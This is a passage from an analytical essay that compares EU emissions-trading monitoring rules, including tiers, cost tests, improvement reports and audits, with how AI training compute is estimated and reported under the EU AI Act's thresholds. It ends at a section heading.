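An operator's excuse for missing a tier may stop being valid after the authority approves the plan. Meters may get cheaper, a fuel that the plant hardly used may become important, or the Commission may raise the reference price. All operators must regularly check whether they can improve their monitoring, and two groups of operators must also send the authority an improvement report.

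The first group consists of operators that use a lower tier than normally required, or the fall-back methodology. How often they report depends on the size of the plant: every year or two for category C, every two or three years for category B, and every four or five years for category A. The usual deadline is 30 June, and the authority can allow a longer interval, up to a maximum, if the operator shows that its reasons will remain valid.

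The operator has to justify the excuse again in the report. The operator of the 200,000-tonne plant would update the three-year average for its oil, get a current price for the meter, and redo the calculation. If the improvement had become feasible and affordable, the operator would have to propose changes to its monitoring plan and a timetable. An operator excused at €20 would have reached this point by its first report after the price change.

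The second group consists of operators whose verifier reported non-conformities or recommended improvements. Non-conformities are departures from the approved monitoring plan, and a verifier can still accept an annual emissions report despite them, as long as they do not materially affect the reported total. The operator must normally respond by 30 June of the same year, explaining how and when it has corrected or will correct each non-conformity, and how and when it will carry out each recommendation.

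For example, the verifier might find that the operator calibrated the oil meter after 18 months when the plan called for 12. That is a non-conformity, and the operator has to fix it. The verifier might also suggest that the meter send its readings directly to the plant's database, because an employee now copies them by hand. That is a recommendation, which the operator can decline by showing that the change would not improve the monitoring or would cost too much. By the 1 percent rule, the change would be worth €31,280 a year for the oil stream alone, which is probably more than the connection would cost.

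An operator doesn't need to file this second kind of report if it has already dealt with all the findings and submitted any necessary changes to its plan. Low-emission plants don't have to report on recommendations but must still respond to non-conformities.

### Whether the tiers are negotiable

A sceptic could argue that the 1.5 percent limit is negotiable in practice, because the operator supplies the cost estimate and knows far more about its own pipework than the authority does. The operator can raise the estimate by choosing an expensive supplier or including avoidable construction work. In the example, the operator must buy the meter if the annual cost is €40,000 but not if it is €110,000, and an official with dozens of plans to approve may not be able to tell which figure is right. Technical infeasibility is even more a matter of judgement, which may differ between authorities in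 different countries.

On the other hand, suppose some category B plants can't measure a major fuel more accurately than to within 5 percent at a sensible cost. Without excuses, the legislator would have to set the limit at 5 percent for all of them, or set it at 1.5 percent and expect some to break the law. Under a 5 percent limit, most plants with a good meter available would have no reason to invest in it. With excuses, the legislator can require 1.5 percent from everyone and put the burden of proof on the operators that fall short.

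The second view is more convincing for the cost test. The operator can't bargain over the reference price or the uncertainty limits, and a verifier has checked the emissions. Only the cost and the current uncertainty remain open to dispute, and the authority can demand quotations and calibration records for them. Even a successful claim lowers a major fuel by only one or two tiers, and the operator has to defend it again in a few years. The sceptic has a better case on technical infeasibility, where the authority has no calculation to check and may have to rely on the operator's engineers.

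The Commission can also use the reference price to greatly change how strict the tiers are in practice. Raising it from €20 to €80 quadrupled what operators can be required to spend on accuracy, without changing any tier. A low price could excuse many operators from meeting strict limits. The test works as well as it does because the official price can be compared with a market price, and training compute has no such price.

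## How plan approval and tiers have worked in practice

After two decades, it is fairly clear how far operators and authorities follow these rules, but much less clear whether the rules have made reported emissions more accurate. Most of the largest plants measure their main fuels at the highest tier. In 2015, however, EU auditors found that national authorities had often supervised the system weakly in its second trading period. Nobody seems to have established how inaccurate the reports would be without approved plans or tiers.

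### From guidelines to regulations

Before the system started, few governments had a reliable count of what their plants emitted. They set the first allocations largely from figures that companies supplied, and a company that overstated its past emissions might get more free allowances. In spring 2006 operators filed their first verified reports, covering 2005. Emissions were about 4 percent below the allowances issued for that year, and the allowance price fell by more than half within weeks.

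Some of the 4 percent surplus may have come from real cuts in emissions, and some from governments that were generous to their own industries, so it does not measure how much companies had exaggerated. But the episode showed how much money could depend on the emissions count.

The European Commission issued its first monitoring guidelines in January 2004. They already contained today's four limits on the uncertainty of fuel quantities and the same thresholds between categories A, B and C. An authority had to approve the operator's method as part of the plant's emissions permit. But each member state applied the guidelines through its own laws and officials, so the same tier could mean different things in different countries.

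New guidelines, adopted in 2007 and used from 2008, dealt largely with cost. They eased the requirements for low-emission plants, added the fall-back methodology and suggested an early version of the cost test. Each country's authority still chose the price used in the test and made the judgement, so one country could excuse an operator from buying a meter that another country would have required.

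The 2012 regulation, which applied from January 2013, bound operators directly. It turned the suggestion about costs into a binding formula with a fixed price, and a companion regulation set common rules for verifiers. A 2009 amendment to the underlying directive had already allowed member states to let operators change a monitoring plan without changing the whole permit. This made plans easier to keep up to date, since plants replace meters and switch fuels much more often than they need a new permit. The 2018 regulation, in use since 2021, clarified and simplified these rules but kept their structure.

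The main accuracy limits for fuel have hardly changed since 2004. Most reforms concerned how much discretion national officials have in applying them, which suggests that lawmakers found it easier to agree on the limits than to get them applied evenly.

### The 2015 audit

The European Court of Auditors' Special Report 6/2015 examined how the Commission and several member states with large emissions ran the system in its second trading period, from 2008 to 2012. The auditors concluded that member states had not implemented monitoring, reporting and verification well or consistently enough. National authorities often did too little to check the verifiers' work, and they made too few inspections at plants.

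The Commission replied that the regulations in force since 2013 had addressed many of these weaknesses. That was a reasonable answer, because the auditors had studied a period when guidelines still applied. But a regulation only removes differences between national laws, and the number of inspectors available to check plants still depends on national budgets.

The auditors' findings show that an authority could approve a sound plan and then know little about whether the operator was following it. The findings don't show that the reported tonnages were wrong, because the auditors examined controls and did not measure emissions again.

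An authority can do a good deal of checking without visiting a site. *Pollutant Release and Transfer Registers (PRTRs) as a Cornerstone*, a review of the public registers in which factories report their pollution, describes the usual checks: comparing one year with the next, looking for outliers, and comparing the report with other available information. It distinguishes these checks from compliance and enforcement.

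Suppose the coal-fired power station with emissions of 665,000 tonnes uses a belt scale that always reads 2 percent low. It would underreport its emissions by about 13,300 tonnes a year, worth more than €1 million at €80 a tonne. Because the scale is always off by the same percentage, no single year would stand out. An inspector or a good verifier who asked to see the scale's last calibration certificate might find the problem in an afternoon, which is why the auditors' criticism of both kinds of check is serious.

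Authorities also had little time to check emissions reports. In the earlier trading periods, operators had to have their emissions verified by the end of March and surrender allowances by the end of April, as *Trading Frictions in Dynamic Cap-and-Trade Markets* (2026) describes. That left an authority about a month to question reports from every plant in the country before operators settled their accounts. It could correct an error later, but only by reopening an account that the operator considered closed. Since 2024, the surrender deadline has been in September, which gives the authority about six months.

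### National authorities and the Commission

The Commission writes most of the detailed rules, but national or regional authorities approve the plans. In Spain, the autonomous communities approve them. In Germany, the federal states did so until the end of the second trading period, when a single federal body, the German Emissions Trading Authority, took over. A central office sees hundreds of similar plants and can notice when one cement works claims it can't install a meter that ten others have installed, though a regional office probably knows the individual plant better.

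The Commission has limited power to take decisions about individual plants away from these authorities. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Kostenlose Zuteilung von Treibhausgasemissionszertifikaten (2026–2030)* (2026) describes a case about free allowances that the EU's General Court ruled on in a judgment of 2 December 2026. Plants whose emissions exceed a benchmark for their product lose 20 percent of their free allowances unless the operator has submitted a plan to become climate-neutral. The Commission had sent Germany a list of plants above the benchmarks, and the German authority relied on it when it told the chemical companies Ineos and Dow that their plants were affected.

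The court annulled the Commission's decision as far as it concerned those plants. The Commission could set the benchmarks, but no legal provision allowed it to identify individual plants in a way that bound the national authority. The judges also held that it had no implied power to do so, because member states could identify the plants themselves.

The case illustrates why uniform rules don't guarantee uniform decisions, although it did not concern monitoring plans and the directive gives the Commission different powers for different tasks. If two authorities judge technical infeasibility differently, the Commission can issue guidance, organise training or take a member state to court for failing to apply EU law, but these are slow or indirect ways to correct one lenient approval.

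### How many plants miss the highest tier

Each country reports to the Commission every year on how it applies the rules, and the Commission summarises the answers in its carbon market reports. The latest, covering 2025, appeared on 9 November 2026, according to InfoEUROPA's *Mercado europeo del carbono en 2025* (2026).

In the reports from around 2020, roughly 7 percent of plants were in category C and about a fifth were in category B. The rest were in category A, and more than half of all plants had low emissions. The strictest requirements therefore applied to less than a third of plants, but those plants produced the great majority of emissions.

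About one in seven category C plants did not meet the highest tier for a major source stream. Between a fifth and a quarter of category B plants had some exception. Only a few dozen plants in the whole system used the fall-back methodology.

Exceptions are common at this rate, but they don't suggest that the highest-tier requirement is meaningless. The reference price was still €20 at the time, so some of these operators would no longer qualify for an exception on cost grounds. The shares also don't measure how closely the authorities examined operators' justifications. An authority that questions every cost estimate and finds most of them sound would produce the same statistic as one that approves every plan without checking. Distinguishing between them would require data on how often authorities return plans for correction, how long approval takes, and which defects are most common. The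 Commission's summaries focus on plans in force and contain little of this information.

The exceptions probably make little difference to the EU's total. Suppose there are 700 category C plants, each emitting 1.5 million tonnes, and 100 of them measure their fuel to within 2.5 percent instead of 1.5. If the errors are independent, the uncertainty of the combined 1.05 billion tonnes rises from about 595,000 tonnes to about 667,000, both around 0.06 percent of the total.

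The exception matters more to an individual operator. The uncertainty in its reported emissions rises by 15,000 tonnes, worth €1.2 million at €80 a tonne, while its competitors may have paid for better meters. The main argument against lax exceptions in this system is therefore fairness between companies, at least as long as the errors aren't all in the same direction.

### Whether the reported figures became more accurate

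No published study appears to isolate the effect of prior approval, or of higher tiers, on the accuracy of reported emissions. Researchers cannot compare similar plants with and without an approved plan, because every plant in the system must have one. Comparing accuracy before and after the 2013 regulations is also difficult, because they arrived together with new verification rules and new methods of allocating allowances.

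The tiers offer a better opportunity. For gas and liquid fuels, the normal limit drops from 5 percent to 1.5 percent when a plant's average emissions pass 50,000 tonnes. Plants just below that line should resemble plants just above it in most other ways, so a researcher could compare the two groups' errors. But nobody knows those errors, and measuring them requires an independent figure for each plant's emissions that is accurate enough to reveal a difference of a few percent.

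Existing independent estimates aren't good enough. *Carbon Monitor Europe near-real-time daily CO2 emissions for 27 EU countries* uses data such as electricity statistics to estimate daily emissions. Its uncertainty is about 10 percent for annual emissions from power generation and 36 percent for industry. It also starts from an existing inventory of national emissions, so it wouldn't be a fully independent check even if it were more precise.

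Researchers can measure a plant's carbon dioxide emissions directly by flying around it and sampling the air. *Measured Canadian oil sands CO2 emissions are higher than estimates* compares such measurements at four large facilities that extract oil from sand with what the companies reported to the Canadian government for 2013. The airborne figures were higher. The smallest statistically significant gap was 13 percent and the largest was 123 percent, or 13 million tonnes a year. For two of the facilities, the researchers confirmed the difference with a second method, which used sulphur dioxide to distinguish carbon dioxide leaving the tall stacks from carbon dioxide released near the ground.

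These facilities were outside the EU system and far more complicated than a gas boiler with one pipe, so the gaps can't be used to estimate errors in Europe. But they show that bottom-up reports can be wrong by much more than the tiers allow. An accurate fuel meter does not correct for emissions that the calculation leaves out. If approval improves accuracy, it may do so mainly by having an official check whether the plan covers every source, rather than through the percentage limits.

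Flights could detect errors of that size, but probably not the effect of a tier. The airborne estimates were uncertain by 12 to 15 percent, and the largest estimate was 25 million tonnes, give or take 3 million. If researchers could measure each plant near the 50,000-tonne line to within 12 percent, the difference between the report and the flight estimate would typically be within 13 percent for plants that meter their fuel to within 5 percent, and within 12.1 percent for plants that meter it to within 1.5 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting such a small contrast, researchers would need about 1,500 plants on each side of the line, far more than there are.

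A consistent bias would be easier to find. If plants below the line understated their emissions by 5 percent on average and plants above it did not, about 26 plants on each side would be enough to detect the difference. A bias of 1 percent would require around 640 on each side. Such a study could therefore rule out widespread large-scale cheating among small plants, but it could not confirm that the better meters are worth their cost.

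Companies that report without an approved plan provide a rough comparison with ETS operators. *Abominable greenhouse gas bookkeeping casts serious doubts on climate intentions* (2023) examined the direct emissions that oil and gas companies disclose voluntarily. For 38.9 percent of the companies on average, the breakdown of emissions did not add up to the reported total. A simple addition check would catch this kind of mistake, and a standard reporting form might prevent it. The paper leaves open whether mandatory reporting, with outside assurance and fines, would improve the figures. Unlike these companies, ETS operators are subject to all three and also have approved plans, so even a perfect record would not show that approval was the cause.

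The absence of big measurement scandals is also weak evidence that measurement is accurate. The system's best-known frauds involved allowance trading. Around 2009, criminals collected value-added tax on allowance sales and disappeared without paying it to the state. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated that this cost governments about €5 billion. In January 2011 the Commission suspended most transfers after hackers stole allowances from national registries. Those crimes came to light because money or allowances were missing. When a meter reads slightly low, nothing goes missing from anyone's account, and the people best placed to notice the error work for the company that benefits from it.

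## How training compute is estimated and how large the errors are

A power station can weigh its coal as it arrives, but AI developers have no comparable meter for floating-point operations, so they calculate training compute from other records. They can multiply the running time of their chips by the speed the chips achieved, or work out how many operations a model of a given design needs to process its training data. For Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model that Meta released in 2024, the two methods' results differ by 10 to 25 percent. Rules about which activities count as training can change a model's total far more, in some cases by a factor of more than 20.

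### What counts as training

Developers usually begin with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. They may then fine-tune it on selected examples and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers may also generate artificial training data, abandon runs that go badly, and use a larger model to teach a smaller one.

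The Commission's July 2025 guidelines count the compute used for pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. If a developer distils a model from a larger one, or quantises it (stores its parameters as less precise numbers to reduce running costs), the total also includes the original model's compute, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains, so a small model can have a very large total.

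According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. They may change as the technology does. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives two 2026 dates for guidelines on general-purpose models, 28 April and 18 July, but the compute criterion it describes is still 10^23 FLOP. 18 July is exactly a year after the original publication, so Mayer Brown is probably describing the same document. No revised version seems to have replaced it.

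Researchers disagree about what an ideal rule would include. In a 2025 study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Heim and three co-authors propose counting a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or produces training material that depends on that model's current state. The study does not represent the Commission's position. Reinforcement learning meets this test because the current version of the model generates the answers used to train it. Generating most synthetic data does not, because a developer could do so at any time and use the data to train several models, much as it would use text written by people.

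Casper and colleagues would count all the compute the developer uses throughout the project to produce the final system. They would exempt open resources that the developer obtained for free and work that only reduces risks to society.

| Activity | Heim and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Count | Count |
| Reinforcement learning | Count | Count |
| Generating reusable synthetic data | Leave out | Count |
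| Abandoned runs | Leave out | Count |
| Training a larger model to act as teacher | Leave out, but count the work of producing its outputs during distillation | Count, unless the teacher is a free, open model |
| Training that only makes the model safer | Count | May leave out |

The recital to the AI Act supports Casper and colleagues' position on synthetic data, since it lists generating such data among the activities that count toward training compute. Heim and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that an inspector can rarely tell which parts of a dataset a model wrote, let alone which model wrote them. They also worry about treating a company that generates its own data differently from one that buys the same data.

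Some companies object that they can't isolate the compute behind synthetic data, because they filter what a model generates and may train on only part of it. If the rule covered everything the model generated, the developer would need to know only how long the chips ran to generate it. The figure would then include compute used for discarded data, but that seems reasonable because somebody could check the figure.

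Researchers disagree about whether to count abandoned runs, and the effect on the total depends on how large those runs are. Heim and colleagues compare failed experiments to earlier research, which helps the whole field rather than one model. Casper and colleagues fear that developers could hide much of their work by labelling it as discarded. Meta trained small test models to decide how large the main Llama 3 model should be. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that each used between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP. A hundred of the largest would add less than 3 percent to the total for the 405-billion-parameter model. But a developer that abandoned a full-scale run near the end and started again could double its total.

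The exemption for safety work probably affects the total less, since developers have typically spent much less compute on this kind of training than on pre-training. It is also hard to apply, because training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and more useful, so a developer could describe the same work either way. Casper and colleagues would rely on the justifications in their itemised accounts, while Heim and colleagues would avoid the problem by not exempting safety work.

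Some cases are not easily settled by either approach. Suppose a developer joins ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into a mixture-of-experts model, which has many specialised parts and uses only a few at a time. The total could be counted as 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Heim and colleagues recommend the smaller figure, because joining models mainly pools abilities the models already have. They concede that a developer could exploit this rule by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones.

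### Counting chip time

The hardware-based estimate is a product of four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × running time × peak speed × utilisation

The peak speed is the manufacturer's theoretical maximum. Utilisation is the share of that speed that the training run achieves. It is typically between 20 and 60 percent, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another.

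This method works for almost any kind of training, since it doesn't depend on what the chips were calculating. It also reveals less about the model's design than the alternative, which is one reason Heim and colleagues prefer it for regulation. But a developer that pays to use another company's model over the internet can't see how many chips that company used. And if the same chips do two jobs at once, only one of which counts as training, the developer may not be able to separate the two jobs.

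The peak speed depends on the number format. For the H100, the chip Meta used for Llama 3.1, NVIDIA gives 989 trillion operations per second in a common 16-bit format and 1,979 trillion in an 8-bit format. A developer that trains in 16-bit numbers but copies the 8-bit speed from the datasheet will get an estimate twice as high as it should be.

Some chips can't reach their official speed, and others exceed it. *LLMQ* (2025), a paper on training models with cheaper hardware, reports how fast several chips performed one large multiplication. An L40S reached about 270 trillion operations per second, about 75 percent of its official speed of 362 trillion, while a 5060 Ti reached 108 percent of its official speed.

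An inaccurate peak speed does not distort the estimate if the developer uses the same figure throughout. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on filtering training data, reports an average speed of 558 trillion operations per second on H100 chips. This is 56 percent of the official peak, or 70 percent of the 794.5 trillion that another source gives as achievable. Multiplying either percentage by its own peak speed gives the correct average speed. Combining the 70 percent with the official peak makes the estimate about 24 percent too high.

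Utilisation is usually the hardest input to get right, and a typical value from another company's model can be badly wrong. EngGPT2, an Italian language model, was trained at 21 percent utilisation in the main part of pre-training, and at 14 and 8 percent in two later stages with longer texts. *EngGPT2* (2026) gives a total of 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP. If the developers had assumed 40 percent throughout, about what Meta achieved, they would have calculated 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP and placed the model above the Commission's lower threshold instead of below it.

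An assumed value can also be too low. *Deep Ignorance* reports achieving 56 percent, so assuming 30 percent would have given an estimate just over half the true figure.

Running time is easier to record, but the developer has to decide how to treat interruptions. During one 54-day period of training Llama 3, Meta's engineers counted 466 interruptions, 419 of them unexpected, yet the company still spent more than 90 percent of the elapsed time on useful training. A developer that multiplied all the elapsed time by the utilisation it measured during uninterrupted training would then overstate its compute by up to 11 percent. Meta also found that training speed varied by 1 to 2 percent over the day because chips slowed down in the midday heat.

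### Counting from the model's design

The architecture-based estimate ignores the chips and uses the size of the model and the amount of data:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. To process one token, the model performs roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Training then requires a second pass, which works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change and takes about four more operations per parameter. If the developer uses the same document twice, it must count those tokens twice.

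The developer can calculate this figure before training begins, because it chooses the model's size and the amount of data in advance. A hardware-based estimate at that stage requires forecasting utilisation.

The formula suits dense transformers, the standard language model design, in which every parameter helps process every token. It can be badly wrong for other designs. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that Thomson Reuters built on Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, an open mixture-of-experts model from Alibaba. The Qwen model has 397 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion of them for each token. A developer that entered the total in the formula, instead of the number used per token, would overstate its compute by a factor of about 23.

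The formula also leaves out attention, the part of a transformer that compares each token with the ones before it. These comparisons take more compute as the text gets longer. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and represents each token with 16,384 numbers. With those dimensions, attention adds about 4 percent to the formula's estimate for texts of 8,192 tokens and about 67 percent for texts of 131,072.

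The formula can also undercount training that involves generating text. Generation takes about two operations per parameter for each token, since there is no backward pass, but the model may generate far more text than it learns from. In one stage of post-training, Meta had its model write between 10 and 30 answers to each question and kept only the best. If the model writes 20 answers of equal length and trains once on the best one, it uses 46 operations per parameter for each token kept, while the formula would give 6. This error hardly mattered when post-training was a small part of the total, but it matters more for models like DeepSeek-R1, whose developer spent roughly 20 percent of its compute on post-training.

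A smaller correction applies when a developer keeps some parameters fixed, because each fixed parameter requires four operations instead of six. Some very low-precision models replace most multiplications with integer additions, so a strict count of floating-point operations would fall sharply. California's definition would still count that work because it includes integer operations.

### Llama 3.1 405B by both methods

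Meta published enough information about Llama 3.1 405B to allow a comparison. It trained the 405-billion-parameter model on 15.6 trillion tokens, using 30.84 million H100 hours. At their official peak speed, the chips could have performed 1.1 × 10^26 operations in that time. Utilisation was 38 to 43 percent, depending on the stage of training, and 41 percent in the stage that used 16,384 chips on texts of ordinary length.

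| Method | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Simple architecture formula | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Detailed architecture calculation, including attention | 4.06 × 10^25 |
| Hardware, 38% utilisation | 4.2 × 10^25 |
| Hardware, 41% utilisation | 4.5 × 10^25 |
| Hardware, 43% utilisation | 4.7 × 10^25 |

The simple formula matches the training budget that Meta gives. Heim and colleagues calculated the detailed figure by allowing for attention and for the roughly 5 percent of training that used very long texts. These adjustments account for more than a third of the gap between the simple formula and the 41 percent hardware estimate.

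Interruptions could account for the rest. If the 30.84 million hours include time when the chips were idle, and Meta spent 90 percent of them on useful training, the hardware estimate at 41 percent utilization falls to 4.05 × 10^25 FLOP. This almost equals the detailed calculation, but partly by luck, because Meta reported only that the share was above 90 percent, and the hours may include some post-training, which the 15.6 trillion tokens do not.

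Even a careful calculation depends on which operations are counted. NVIDIA counts 2.17 × 10^16 operations to train the same model on one text, apparently of 8,192 tokens. At that rate, training on 15.6 trillion tokens would take 4.13 × 10^25 operations, without allowing for longer texts. NVIDIA's figure is probably higher because it includes comparisons between each token and later ones, which the model ignores when it predicts the next word. Whether a chip performs or skips these operations depends on the software, so a rule that required 1 percent accuracy would have to specify how to count them.

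The two methods are also less independent than they look. Developers usually calculate utilisation by multiplying the tokens processed per second by the operations the model should need per token, then dividing by the chips' combined peak speed. The figure for operations per token comes from the architecture-based method. When the developer puts this utilisation into the hardware formula, the peak speed cancels out and the result is again tokens multiplied by operations per token. A mistake in the operations per token therefore makes both estimates wrong by the same percentage.

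Comparing the two can still reveal a wrong number of hours, or a utilisation that the developer measured only on a day when training ran well. An authority that wanted an independent check would need a speed that did not depend on the developer's own count, perhaps from counters inside the chips. Using those counters raises the question of whether to include repeated calculations. To save memory, some developers delete intermediate results and calculate them again later. If they recalculate everything, the chips perform about eight operations per parameter for each token instead of six, a third more, without any benefit to the finished model. Casper and colleagues would count this extra work, but the usual measure of utilisation leaves it out.

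For newer models, developers sometimes publish the number of tokens and the chip hours but not the utilisation. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists both for Apertus-70B and Olmo 3.1, two openly published models. Dividing the result of the simple formula by what the chips could have done at full speed gives an implied utilisation:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Chip hours | Simple formula (FLOP) | Implied utilisation |
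|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 30.84 million | 3.8 × 10^25 | 35% |
| Apertus-70B | 70 billion | about 15 trillion | about 6 million | 6.3 × 10^24 | 29% |
| Olmo 3.1 | 32 billion | 6.1 trillion | about 1.38 million | 1.2 × 10^24 | 24% |

All three values are plausible, especially if the hours include some idle time or other work. An official could do this check in a few minutes, and a result of 3 percent or 95 percent would show that something was wrong. But the check can't detect moderate errors. If Meta had reported 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, a third too low, the implied utilisation would have been 23 percent, which would have raised little suspicion.

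### Whether measurement or definition matters more

Heim and colleagues compared the two methods for 23 models whose developers had published the necessary details. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a spread of 0.68. They also cite earlier research that found the methods differ by at most a factor of two, even when researchers have to guess some inputs.

Outsiders who have to infer more of the inputs make larger errors. Epoch AI, a research group that maintains a public database of AI models, treats even the training compute estimates it labels "confident" as accurate only to within a factor of about three. Its range is wider for models whose developers publish almost nothing.

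A developer with complete records should do much better than these figures suggest. If it knows its chip hours to within 1 percent and its average utilisation to within 5 percent, and the two errors are independent, the formula from the emissions rules gives a combined uncertainty of about 5.1 percent. Nobody seems to have tested how close real developers come to this. A consistent bias would not average out, as with a faulty belt scale. For example, a company that always measured utilisation in its best hour would overstate its compute however long training lasted.

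When the two methods disagree, Heim and colleagues suggest taking the harmonic mean, an average that leans towards the smaller number. For Llama 3.1 405B, the harmonic mean of the simple formula and the 41 percent hardware estimate would be 4.1 × 10^25, and the ordinary average would be almost the same. The choice of average could matter near a threshold. If one method gave 0.8 × 10^25 and the other 1.3 × 10^25, the ordinary average would be 1.05 × 10^25, just above the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, while the harmonic mean would be 0.99 × 10^25, just below it. A regulator more worried about missing a dangerous model than about inconveniencing a developer might prefer the ordinary average, or the higher figure.

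Now consider a developer that owns a dense model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. It has this model write 5 trillion tokens, adds 5 trillion tokens of ordinary text, and trains a new model with 30 billion parameters on the combined 10 trillion. The new model's total depends on the rule:

| What the developer counts | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Training the new model | 1.8 × 10^24 |
| The above, plus generating the synthetic data | 5.9 × 10^24 |
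| The above, plus training the larger model | 4.4 × 10^25 |

The highest figure is 24 times the lowest, and only the highest exceeds 10^25. All three could be accurate to within 1 percent, so the developer would still not know which one to report even with perfect counters on every chip.

Whether measurement error or the definition of what counts matters more depends on the kind of model. For Llama 3.1 405B, where Meta spent most of the compute on one large pre-training run, measurement errors and disagreements about what counts are probably of similar size, and neither brings the total close to 10^25. For small models that learn from large ones, the definition matters far more. Reinforcement learning is making the definition matter more for other models too, because developers spend more of their compute on generating text and there are more ways to count that compute.

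This resembles the situation at the oil sands facilities, where a better fuel meter might not have closed the gap between reported and measured emissions. The reverse is true at most power stations, where the rules leave little doubt about which fuels to include and much of the effort goes into meters.

### What developers must report now

The Commission's guidelines accept either method and apply a 30 percent margin to the reported figure, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. If Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, the true total could be between 2.7 and 4.9 × 10^25, so every estimate in the comparison above would be acceptable.

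The 30 percent margin for training compute estimates is four times the 7.5 percent that the emissions rules allow in their lowest tier for fuel. It also seems to have no set confidence level, such as the 95 percent in the emissions rules, so an AI developer has to decide for itself how sure it needs to be.

A 30 percent margin is still strict enough to rule out some careless estimates. The EngGPT2 developers would have missed it if they had assumed a utilisation of 40 percent, as would the developers of the *Deep Ignorance* models if they had assumed 30 percent. A developer that measures its utilisation and records its hours should meet the margin. So in practice, the margin requires developers to use their own data instead of a typical value, much as the higher tiers for emission factors require a laboratory analysis instead of a default. The margin doesn't settle what should be estimated,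 which a developer has to know before it can say how accurate its estimate is.

Developers must also keep records of how they made the estimate, according to Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. Annex XI of the AI Act requires their technical documentation to cover the computational resources used for training (such as the number of floating-point operations), training time and energy consumption. They must keep this documentation up to date. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from this documentation duty unless the model poses systemic risk.

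The Commission's voluntary Code of Practice includes a standard form for this documentation. Developers use it to report training compute to two significant figures, as in 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and to describe their method. Rounding to two figures changes a number by at most 5 percent, so the form requires more precision than the guidelines do. The second digit may mean very little, because a developer that reports 2.4 × 10^25 could have used anything from 1.7 to 3.1 × 10^25 and still be within the margin the guidelines allow.

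Estimation errors also affect companies that modify other developers' models. According to the European Commission, such a company takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The company must estimate both amounts, and it may know little about how much compute the original used. Suppose it estimates 3 × 10^24 FLOP for the original and 0.9 × 10^24 for the modification. The ratio is 30 percent, just below the limit. If each estimate could be wrong by 30 percent, the true ratio could be anywhere from 16 to 56 percent.

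More companies will probably have to make these calculations. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that tens of models would probably pass the 10^25 threshold in the following months and that the Commission had not committed to raising it.

The Commission could make the calculation more uniform. Article 53 of the AI Act allows it to adopt binding rules on how developers measure and calculate the items in Annex XI, including training compute, so that their documentation is "comparable and verifiable". The guidelines are not such rules, so for now each developer chooses its own method and describes it in documents that the AI Office may not ask to see until the model is finished.

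## Whether required accuracy should follow size or closeness to a threshold

The Commission allows the same 30 percent margin for a model just over the legal threshold and for one fifty times larger. Under the emissions rules, larger emitters usually have to measure more exactly, because every tonne has a price. But most AI laws use a compute figure only to decide whether a model is above or below a threshold, so models near the threshold need careful measurement, and a very rough estimate is enough for the largest ones.

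### Where an estimate leaves the answer in doubt

Call the threshold T and the margin m, so that the true total lies between (1 − m) and (1 + m) times the developer's estimate. The model is above the line if even the lowest value in that range exceeds T, and below it if even the highest value falls short. The answer is therefore in doubt only when:

T/(1 + m) < estimate < T/(1 − m)

For the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, this gives:

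| Margin | Estimates that leave the answer in doubt (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5 × 10^24 to 1.05 × 10^25 |
| 10% | 9.1 × 10^24 to 1.11 × 10^25 |
| 30% | 7.7 × 10^24 to 1.43 × 10^25 |
| 50% | 6.7 × 10^24 to 2.0 × 10^25 |

A run of 5 × 10^26 is above the threshold with any of these margins. It would still be above the threshold if its developer had overstated the total by a factor of almost 50.

The edges in the table are approximate. If the margin is a 95 percent range, as in the emissions rules, a model at the edge still has about a 2.5 percent chance of being on the wrong side of the threshold.

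The calculation also works in reverse. The largest margin that still gives a definite answer is the distance between the estimate and the threshold, divided by the estimate. For Llama 3.1 405B, estimated at 3.8 × 10^25, that is about 74 percent. All the estimates for that model, by either method, are between 10^25 and 10^26, so reconciling them would not change any of Meta's legal duties.

Few models are likely to be so close to 10^25 FLOP that measurement error leaves in doubt whether they exceed it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projects the total compute available for training and divides it among models of different sizes. Its median forecast for the end of 2026 is 77 models above 10^25 FLOP and 24 above 10^26, which leaves 53 in between. Models ten times larger get about ten times as much compute in total, so each tenfold band contains roughly the same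 number of models. If models are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP and just below that range, about 14 would be in doubt with a 30 percent margin of error and about 5 with a 10 percent margin.

This calculation is rough, because their 90 percent interval for the number of models above 10^25 runs from 51 to 119. The 14 models also accumulated over several years, and by the same calculation only about four new ones appeared in 2026. An authority could examine four cases a year individually.

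This assumes that everyone agrees on what to count. The total for the small model trained on a larger model's outputs could be 1.8 × 10^24 or 4.4 × 10^25 depending on the counting rule, and measuring more accurately would not determine which rule to use.

### Three rules compared

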